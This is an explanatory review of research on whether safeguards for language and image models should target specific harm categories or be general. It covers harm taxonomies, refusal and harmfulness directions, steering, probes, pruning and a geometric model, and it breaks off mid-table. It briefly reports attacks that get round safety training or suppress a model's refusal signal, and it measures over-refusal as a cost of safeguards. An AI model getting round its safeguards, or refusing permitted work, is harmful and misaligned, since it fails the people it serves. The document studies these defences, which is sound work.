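# Should AI safety interventions target specific harms or be general-purpose?

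## What makes a safety intervention specific or general?

A safety intervention is a change or addition that a developer makes to an AI model so that it produces less harmful output. Developers of language and image models usually work from a list of harm categories, such as malware, hate speech and self-harm. They can build a separate safeguard for each category or a single safeguard against unsafe content in general.

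*SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a studio that wants a language model to play the characters in a crime game. The characters have to discuss crimes, so a general filter against unsafe content would block a good part of the game. With a separate safeguard for each category of harm, the studio could allow talk of crime and still guard against other harms, such as hate speech. But it would have to build and test each safeguard, and it would have none for a harm missing from its list. For those reasons, a company with an all-purpose chatbot might prefer a single general safeguard, if one safeguard does cover every harm. Whether it does depends partly on what happens inside the model and partly on how the list divides up harm.

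### How lists of harms draw their borders

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the twelve hazard categories that MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics, uses to grade chatbots. Five are physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). Another five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), are "contextual", so a developer can switch off these categories where such content does no harm. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models, several leading laboratories use this taxonomy as a reference point, while other organisations use their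 own definitions.

Those other definitions cut harm up differently. The Qwen team, which makes Alibaba's language models, sets out nine categories in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues squeeze the MLCommons list into seven. The same content lands in different places:

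| Content | AILuminate (12) | Qwen3Guard (9) | da Cruz Filho and colleagues (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making an illegal firearm | Nonviolent crimes | Violent | Physical harm |
| Hate speech against an ethnic group | Hate | Unethical acts | Hate and defamation |
| A damaging lie about a living person | Defamation | Unethical acts | Hate and defamation |
| Help with hacking | Nonviolent crimes | Non-violent illegal acts | Illicit acts |
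| Text that infringes a novel's copyright | Intellectual property | Copyright violation | Sensitive information |

Some of these borders were drawn for convenience. The seven-category list merges hazards that had too little public training data for a separate class, or that shared the features a detector would pick up. Other borders follow the law. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for Singapore that classes slurs about sexuality as insults, not hate, because sexuality is not among the protected traits it takes from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. MLCommons has also changed one of its own borders. It put non-sexual child abuse under non-violent crimes in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), but moved it to violent crimes in version 1.0.

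How a list divides harms affects whether a safeguard looks specific or general. Suppose a safeguard against violent crime also blocks instructions for making nerve gas. On the twelve-category list, it covers two categories, but the seven-category list puts both harms in one. Results from studies that use different lists are therefore hard to compare, and relabelling the data takes work. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged nine datasets into 15 categories and found that carrying over the original labels introduced mismatches. It had three models relabel the data and sent the cases on which the models disagreed to human annotators.

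### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and these vectors are called its activations. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running sum, usually called the residual stream (*Undercurrent*, 2026). *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studies Llama models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Roughly speaking, early layers carry information about the form of the text, and deeper layers carry more about its meaning.

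Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space of vectors. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes the difference of means as the most widely used way to find one. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, records the activations at some layer, averages each set, and subtracts. In the version that *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) gives, the direction at layer $\ell$ is

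$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_\ell(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_\ell(p)$$

where $h_\ell(p)$ is the activation at the final token of prompt $p$. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, and what differs between them remains. If $D_{\text{harmful}}$ holds only prompts about malware, the result is a category direction; if it pools prompts from many harms, the result is a generic direction. (Some researchers subtract the other way round, so that the vector points towards safety, and some average over all tokens.)

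The subtraction also keeps unintended differences between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are all about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, the resulting direction partly represents chemistry. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had GPT-4 write a harmless question on the same topic as each harmful one. They also tried ordinary instructions on miscellaneous topics as the harmless set, so even a category direction can be computed using a generic harmless set. Models with safety training tend to refuse harmful prompts, so the two sets can also differ in refusal, which has a separate direction from harm.

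To compare two directions $a$ and $b$, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

In a model whose activations have just two numbers, the hate-speech direction might be (1, 0) and the violence direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and moving an activation one unit along the hate-speech direction also moves it 0.6 units along the violence direction. If the fraud direction is (0, 1), its similarity to the hate-speech direction is 0, and the same move changes nothing along it. If the self-harm direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the similarity is −0.6, so moving an activation one unit away from hate speech moves it 0.6 units towards self-harm.

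In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 between two harm directions would be far more than chance, though it would be unremarkable in two dimensions. Cosine similarity also doesn't determine the effect on the output, because later layers transform the activations further.

### Steering, detection and removal

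Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while the model runs. The developer replaces an activation $h$ with $h + m\,v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $m$ sets the strength. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change, so the developer can adjust $m$, or swap one category's vector for another's, between conversations. Safety guidance is a similar method for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the method compares the model's prediction for the user's prompt with its prediction for a list of harmful keywords, and pushes the image away from the prediction for those keywords.

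Detection doesn't change the output unless the detector flags something. A probe is a small classifier that typically computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and compares it with a threshold. Its weights also form a vector, and *HarmThoughts* (2026) lists them as one possible source of a steering direction. However, probing and steering can work best at different layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in one 7-billion-parameter model, probes were most accurate at layer 27, while steering had the most effect at layer 20.

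Other classifiers, often called guard models, are language models that read the text of a request or a reply. Developers can combine the two kinds. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage. It can also be unclear whether a detector counts as one safeguard or several. The classifier of da Cruz Filho and colleagues is a single model with seven outputs, and an operator can adjust the threshold for each output separately.

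Removal changes the model's weights. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) defines unlearning as selectively removing information while keeping the model generally useful. One simple method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material. Another form of removal is pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. Engineers mostly prune to make models smaller, but they can also use pruning to target a behaviour. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from a model whose safeguards they had disabled and estimated how much each weight helped to produce those answers. Among the weights that contributed most, they spared those that also mattered for ordinary tasks and zeroed the rest, around 0.001% of the model or less. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the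 risks, so the pruning damaged the production of harmful answers and not the knowledge behind them.

### Built from many harms, or acting on many

In this literature, "general" can mean that an intervention's makers built it from many harm categories or that it acts on many. People conflate the two meanings, but an intervention can be general in one sense and not the other.

An intervention designed around one specific harm can still reduce many others. In the pruning experiment, Orgad and colleagues used only malware examples to choose which weights to remove, but the pruned models also produced much less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

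The reverse case comes from Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, who tested safety guidance on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They varied the harmful keywords from which the guidance steered away, and counted how often prompts still led to harmful images:

| Guidance away from | Harmful rate, sexual prompts | Harmful rate, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
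| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All categories together | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Guidance built from every category worked fairly well against violence. But almost half the prompts for sexual content still produced harmful images, compared with about one in thirty under guidance built for that category. Xiang and colleagues pooled the categories by stringing all the keywords together, as existing methods do, which is a crude way to combine them. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that a safeguard built from many categories will protect well against each of them, but it doesn't rule out a pooled safeguard that works.

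### Four things to measure

The same table holds three of the four quantities that a developer needs in order to choose. One is the effect on the intended category. Guidance away from sexual content cut the rate on sexual prompts by 64 percentage points. A general safeguard is intended for every category, so its average effect can hide large differences between them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports detectors' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a detector misses violations or raises false alarms. In its Instagram domain, the guard models tested averaged 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

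Transfer is the effect that an intervention built from one category of harm has on another. For example, guidance away from sexual content halved the rate on violent prompts, although it did not target violence. To measure transfer fairly, researchers have to keep the two categories separate in the data, because otherwise some of the apparent transfer would be overlap. A request for malware that steals personal data belongs to both malware and privacy, so Orgad and colleagues dropped such prompts from the malware set before testing how an intervention built from that set affected privacy violations.

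Interference occurs when an intervention aimed at one category makes results worse in another. Guidance away from hate raised the rate on sexual prompts from 67.2% to 72.4%. The rise is small compared with the drop from matching guidance, but it means a studio that adds a hate-speech safeguard to its image tool could end up with more sexual images than before.

The remaining quantity is the burden on harmless requests, which takes two forms. One is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, and that the newer system refused 0.05% of them during a month of real traffic. Many safety benchmarks can't measure over-refusal because all their prompts are harmful, so a safeguard that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues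 therefore set aside 600 harmless prompts, weighted towards ones that look like violations, and found that the 8-billion-parameter guard model they used as a teacher wrongly flagged 4.8% of them.

A safety intervention can also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B away from hate, harassment and violence, unsafe responses fell from 92.5% to zero in their best setting, but the helpfulness score dropped from 0.955 to 0.519 and the text became less coherent. Unlearning can make a model worse at harmless tasks closely related to what it removes. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for knowledge with both dangerous and legitimate uses.

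Few studies report all four quantities. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), evaluations of unlearning have mostly checked whether the target knowledge is gone and whether the model keeps its general ability. Those two checks don't measure transfer to other harms or interference with them.

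## Do different harms have different directions inside a model?

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. If requests about weapons, fraud and hate speech all led to refusal through this same direction, a developer could guard against all of them by acting on it. Researchers have since computed directions for separate kinds of harm and compared them. Their results range from nearly identical directions to almost perpendicular ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how they chose their prompts and whether they measured harm or refusal.

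### One dominant direction for 55 harms

The strongest evidence for a single direction comes from *Death by a Thousand Directions* by Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025). They trained one linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They used each probe's weight vector as the direction for its category.

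To find out how many directions it takes to account for all 55, they put the weight vectors side by side in a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This yields a set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the vectors' total squared length (their "energy") each one accounts for. If $s_i$ is the singular value of the $i$-th direction, the effective rank at a threshold $\tau$ is

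$$K(\tau) = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{55} s_i^2} \ge \tau \right\}$$

In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the energy in the 55 probe vectors, so a typical probe must have had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to that direction. If the vectors had been perpendicular and equally long, reaching 95% would have taken 53 directions. One direction also dominated in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, though with a smaller share of the energy.

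Steering away from the dominant direction made Llama's answers safer. On 100 harmful requests, the model gave safe answers to 89 without steering and to all 100 at the best setting, though its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell slightly. The unsteered model left little room for improvement, so a harder test is more informative. Against an automated method for getting round safety training, steering cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%. But Shah and colleagues steered only with the dominant direction, so their experiment doesn't show whether a category's own direction would have worked better.

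Two of their other results count against a single axis. First, they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were also highly accurate, so the first direction didn't hold all the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Second, the probes did poorly on unfamiliar data. The researchers combined all 55 into one detector, which flagged a prompt if any probe did, and ran it on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark and 100 school maths problems. Mean accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The errors were mostly harmful requests that none of the 55 probes flagged.

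### What the harmless prompts contribute

Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and all 55 used the same ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Reusing those ten put the same accidental differences in length, phrasing and subject matter into every probe, which pulled the 55 vectors together. Probes trained on 55 harmless subjects, such as gardening and football, against the same ten prompts might have lined up too. Without that comparison, an effective rank of 1 doesn't establish that the shared direction is about harm.

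The probes' highest-scoring words give more reason for doubt. Shah and colleagues list the top ten for several probes, and the lists for weapons and data theft share nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

The small sample also weakens the evidence on the other side. There are many ways to separate twenty prompts in 4,096 dimensions, so it isn't surprising that a second probe succeeds after the first direction is removed. Each probe's held-out accuracy is measured on a tenth of the data, or about two prompts' worth of text.

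Maruyama and Pace used far more data in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, with 1,000 prompts for each of seven harm categories. They tracked the category directions across 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, from before training to the finished chat model. In the finished model, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons formed a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination were further from the cluster, and privacy was furthest. The seven directions had a good deal in common at every stage of training but never merged into one.

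Some of this arrangement already existed in the first snapshot, when the model's weights were still random. The model had not yet learned anything about harm, so the pattern must have come from the prompts themselves. Maruyama and Pace, who also took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, found that the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at this snapshot. They then had a language model reword the test prompts. For some categories, the AUROC at this snapshot (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum. Something about the form of the privacy prompts distinguishes them even in an untrained network, which may partly explain why privacy looks so separate.

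The arrangement of these directions changed during training, mostly early on. Later fine-tuning to follow instructions moved the directions for privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction. So wording doesn't explain all of the arrangement, but neither study cleanly measures how much it explains.

### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

The studies above compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of refusal, using eleven groups of prompts that a model should decline or often declines. Six groups concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Four have nothing to do with harm: requests that are incomplete, that nobody could answer, that exceed the model's abilities, or that treat the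 model as a person. The eleventh tests over-refusal. For each group, they computed a difference of means between 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones, at the end of the prompt, just before the reply.

In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, pairs of the eleven directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Sampling variation doesn't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same group had mean similarities of at least 0.95.

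That range describes refusals in general, however, and most of the low values involve the groups unrelated to harm. The four content-policy groups that come from one benchmark, SorryBench, are much more alike:

| Direction | Hate speech | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
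| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

A developer who asks whether hate speech and crime have different refusal directions would conclude from this table that they barely do.

The source of the prompts may matter as much as the harm, though. Two of the eleven directions are meant to represent harm in general, and each comes from a broad dataset of unsafe requests, one from WildGuardMix and the other from CoCoNot. Their similarity is only 0.66, lower than that of any two SorryBench categories. The harmless prompts for all of these directions came from WildGuardMix, so the four SorryBench directions share whatever distinguishes SorryBench's prompts from WildGuardMix's. Some of their similarity could therefore come from the prompts' style. The SorryBench categories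 are also coarse, with "crime" alone combining 19 of the benchmark's 44 finer classes.

Joad and colleagues checked whether subject matter explains the differences between their directions. They labelled every prompt by topic and found that each group covered many topics; politics and law appeared in all eleven. They also had a language model rewrite prompts to keep the topic but change the natural reason for refusing. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the new direction, refusals that cited the model's nature or limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Other rewrites had smaller effects, and two had none. On balance, the directions seem to follow the reason for refusing more than the topic, which would help explain why harms that a model refuses for the same reason have similar directions.

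### Steering along different refusal directions

Despite the different angles, steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. In the main comparison on Gemma, the model refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts whichever direction the researchers added. But it also refused 93% to 100% of harmless ones. At that strength the model declines nearly everything, so any two directions would look alike. The appendix gives results at lower strengths, which are more telling. Each cell shows the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones:

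| Direction added (Gemma) | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Crime | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 93% / 21% | 99% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 98% / 88% |

Hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics stay within a few points of each other all the way, and with 100 prompts of each kind, gaps that small could be noise. The advice direction is the exception: at strength 30 it causes many more false refusals for the same gain. The direction for incomplete requests looks gentler at that strength, but it also refuses less harm, and the crime direction at strength 10 beats it on both counts. (Oddly, every direction at strength 10 gives less over-refusal than the 50% with which the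 unsteered model starts in this balanced test set.)

Refusal directions for different harms also have nearly identical effects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At a moderate strength, the four SorryBench directions made the model refuse 56% to 60% of harmful prompts and 30% to 33% of harmless ones, so excessive strength alone doesn't explain the similarity.

If the studio with the crime game adds the hate-speech refusal direction to every conversation, its characters will probably stop discussing crimes as well, because the direction makes the model refuse more in general.

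The directions differ more in how they make the model refuse. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every refusal they examined cited the model's own nature or limits. The four content-policy directions, from SorryBench, resemble each other even in their style of refusal. Each produced mostly refusals on grounds of safety or ethics, from 72% for hate speech to 100% for inappropriate topics and advice.

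Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied refusal style further with two groups of prompts: harmful requests, and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. The directions for the two groups had a similarity of 0.25 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. When the researchers added the direction for harmful content to questions about the model, Gemma still mostly refused, but in different words. Words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while a random direction of the same size gave at most 2.16. A classifier fitted to the two groups without neutral prompts separated them fully, which rules out a shared baseline as the source of the difference. The work on 55 harms lacked this check. The evidence is weak because each group had only ten prompts, and since questions about a system prompt aren't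 a harm category, the result is more informative about refusal than about how weapons differ from hate speech.

### Removing a direction, and what the directions share

Removing a direction from the activations tests whether the model's refusals depend on it. According to the main text of Joad and colleagues, removing a single direction derived from safety prompts left 6% or less of Gemma's refusals in the four SorryBench categories, but between 34% and 45% in the four groups unrelated to harm. That would mean that harm categories share one refusal mechanism and that other refusals rely partly on something else.

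One of the paper's tables seems to contradict this. In that table, removing the direction from the WildGuardMix safety prompts reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 14.1% of Llama's and 12.5% of Qwen-7B-Chat's. The most likely explanation is that the text and the table describe different directions. The appendix includes another direction, computed from a curated sample of the same dataset, and removing it reversed 76% of Gemma's refusals. Both samples contained 32 harmful prompts, so in this experiment the choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the choice of harm category.

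The case for a common core also rests on a direction that pools prompts from all eleven groups. In the main table, this direction reverses between 70% and 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Those figures match the result for the curated sample in one model and the best of five runs of another selection method in the other two. When the researchers took equal numbers of prompts from each group, the average over five runs was 35% for Qwen, 38% for Llama and 46% for Gemma. The direction from crime prompts alone reversed 48%, 39% and 14%. In two of the three models, then, a direction from a single category reversed at least as many refusals as the average pooled one, which is further evidence that an intervention built from many harms doesn't necessarily act on more of them.

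Joad and colleagues also looked for the common core with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable kind of content. For each of the eleven groups, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones, then compared the top 1,000 across groups. At a middle layer of Gemma, hate speech and crime shared 951 of these features, and even the least similar pair of groups shared 767. There were also specialised features outside this common core, such as one for harassment and one for help with crimes.

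The size of the core is doubtful. The paper reports that all eleven lists share 893 features at that layer, which is impossible if some pairs share only 767. Each list is also very long, at 1,000 features. In the autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used at the same layer of the same model, only about 91 features are active at a time, so many of the listed features may have little to do with refusal. Some features also can't be given a single label. One appeared to represent requests with missing input in the combined data, but malware and the exposure of personal details in the crime prompts. A shared core with a specialised tail is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the proportions are unreliable.

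### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

A model can recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such cases to distinguish how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that chat software adds. They located the cluster of harmful prompts that the model refused and the cluster of harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. These mistakes were harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it refused.

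Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one, so this point gives a harmfulness direction. At the end of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, which gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

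Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt can make a model refuse, so refusal alone can't show that they do different things. The researchers devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They described a request to the model and told it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the unsteered answer was "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", which in this test means the request is harmless. The refusal direction apparently promotes words that sound like refusal, regardless of what they mean in context.

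They also report that harmfulness directions vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more alike. This explains a good part of the dispute. Joad and colleagues measured activations just before the reply, where activations reflect the decision to refuse, and found similar directions across content-policy categories. Maruyama and Pace compared harmful and harmless prompts whether or not the model refused them, and found distinct directions for different categories. A model may represent fraud and hate speech as different kinds of harm and still refuse both in much the same way. The result for the 55 probes is harder to explain this way, because those probes also targeted harmfulness but had nearly identical directions. The most plausible reason is that they all used the same ten harmless prompts.

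Developers can use refusal directions as a general control, but these directions give them little scope to treat one harm differently from another. The information needed to tell harms apart seems to lie in the harmfulness directions, at an earlier point in the prompt, so an intervention meant to be specific has a better chance of working there.

Harmfulness and refusal are harder to separate in practice. The usual refusal direction mixes the two because it comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Joad and colleagues tried to isolate refusal in Gemma by comparing refused and answered prompts that were all harmless. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual one. The same comparison among harmful prompts gave a direction with a similarity of about 0.5. The usual refusal direction may therefore contain a large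 harmfulness component. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that refused harmless prompts lie near refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt, though the directions from harmless refusals were also less stable than the others.

A replication of the test with "Certainly" and "No" had mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the harmfulness direction changed a third of the answers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it appeared to change 23%, but under a stricter comparison with a random direction of the same size it changed none.

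Some experiments do find different refusal directions for different harms. *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, a small replication with ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per category, found three different directions for safety-related, law-breaking and policy-related requests. *Refusal is complicated as hell* reports two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for two harm categories. It leaves some details for a later paper, so the result is hard to weigh. If it holds up, it is the clearest exception to the pattern of similar directions across harms.

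Some researchers see the separation between harmfulness and refusal as a weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that certain attacks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC (2026)* presents a training method that links the two directions, so that a model is more likely to refuse when it represents a request as harmful.

### What refusal depends on

If a model represents refusal similarly across harms but represents harmfulness differently, refusal may depend on one general signal of harm or on richer information about what is wrong with a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in Olmo 3 7B with 42 matched pairs of requests, each with one acceptable request and one unacceptable one. He copied part of the activations from one request into the model's processing of the other, then measured how far the model's refusal signal and moral judgement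 shifted.

The copied part came from a set of directions that represent moral content. As the set grew from 1 direction to 3, 8 and 16, copying it reproduced 5%, 46%, 59% and 66% of the full effect on moral judgement. For refusal, the share rose from 3% with 1 direction to 27% with 3, then was 22% to 24% with 8 and 16. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on harm, but not on the wider moral content that the model uses in its judgements. This contrast is uncertain because there were only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero.

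Other models behave differently. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moral content accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and a single harm direction for 59%. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but with too few pairs to be conclusive. A safeguard that relies on one general harm signal could therefore work better in Olmo than in Llama. Because the experiment treats harm as a single quantity, it doesn't show whether a privacy violation triggers refusal through the same mechanism as a request for a weapon.

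Even a single harm's direction may change from layer to layer. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) used social media posts about self-harm to compute a self-harm direction at every layer of four small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). Neighbouring layers had similar directions, with mean cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but the mean between the first and last thirds of a network was only 0.14 to 0.38. That is lower than the similarity between the directions for hate speech and incomplete requests in Gemma. Comparisons between categories therefore mean little unless the directions come from the same layer, and a steering vector from an early layer may not work in a late one.

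The same study found that one direction can hold only part of what a model represents about a harm. In Gemma-3-4B, probes that could use the whole activation detected self-harm about as well as, or better than, probes in the best other model. But along the difference-of-means direction, the two groups of posts overlapped more than in any other model, which suggests that the signal is spread over many dimensions. Performance also varied with the data, with the best probes reaching an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82 on a collection of posts that included figurative talk of suicide and news about it, and 0.92 to 0.97 on one with cleaner labels. Two teams could compute "the self-harm direction" for the same model and get different vectors.

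## How much would one shared direction cover, given that geometry?

If harms have different but related directions, a developer could average those directions into one and use it against all the harms. Simple geometry gives an estimate of how closely the average would line up with each harm's direction, including those left out of the average. The model below is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies.

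### A model with equally spaced directions

Take $k$ harm categories whose directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ all have length 1, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine similarity $r$. Their mean is $m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i u_i$. Multiplying the sum by itself gives $k$ products of a direction with itself, each equal to 1, and $k(k-1)$ products of two different directions, each equal to $r$. The squared length of the mean is therefore

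$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The dot product of the mean with any one member happens to be the same number. Dividing it by the length of the mean gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(m,u_i)=\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

Now add a harm that the developer didn't list, with a direction $w$ that also has similarity $r$ to each of the others. Its dot product with the mean is $r$, so

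$$\cos(m,w)=r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

With eleven categories and $r = 0.5$, which is within the typical range that Joad and colleagues found for refusal directions in Gemma, the mean has a similarity of 0.74 to each member and 0.68 to the new harm. A direction borrowed from one other category would manage only 0.5. No other single direction has a higher average similarity to the eleven than their mean does. For other values of $r$, again with eleven categories:

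| Similarity between any two categories ($r$) | Mean and a member | Mean and a new harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The lower the similarity, the harder the developer has to steer. At similarity $c$, moving an activation one unit along a category's own direction takes a push of $1/c$ units along the shared one, which also moves the activation $\sqrt{1-c^2}/c$ units sideways. For the mean of eleven at 0.74, the push is 1.35 units and the sideways movement is 0.91. For a borrowed direction at 0.5, the push is 2 units and the sideways movement is 1.73. In this model, when the developer uses the mean to steer away from one harm, the sideways movement is away from the other harms, which suits a company that wants to block all of them but not the studio with the crime game.

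Adding categories to the pool improves coverage of harms outside it but reduces coverage of those inside. At $r = 0.5$, the mean of two categories has a similarity of 0.87 to each member and 0.58 to a new harm. For the mean of 55 categories, the figures are 0.71 and 0.70. Both approach $\sqrt{r}$ as the number of categories, $k$, grows, because $(1+(k-1)r)/k$ approaches $r$. Most of the gain for harms outside the pool therefore comes from the first ten or so categories.

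That gain depends on the new harm being about as similar to the listed harms as they are to each other. Privacy might not be, since Maruyama and Pace found that it lay furthest from the other categories. A harm with a similarity of 0.2 to each of the eleven listed harms would have a similarity of only 0.27 to their mean.

Averaging can also cancel directions out. If two categories point in exactly opposite directions, their mean is zero. A mixed case is more dangerous because it's harder to notice. If ten categories have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and an eleventh has −0.5 to all of them, the mean of all eleven has a similarity of 0.74 to each of the ten but −0.59 to the eleventh. Steering away from that mean would push the model towards the eleventh harm. Opposed directions are one possible reason guidance away from hate led an image generator to produce more sexual images.

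### Comparing the published figures

Real directions aren't equally spaced, but the similarities that Joad and colleagues published allow the same calculation. For each of their four SorryBench categories, one can average the other three directions and compare the result with the category's own:

| Category left out | Similarity to the mean of the other three | Similarity to the nearest single category |
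|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Crime | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.79 | 0.80 |

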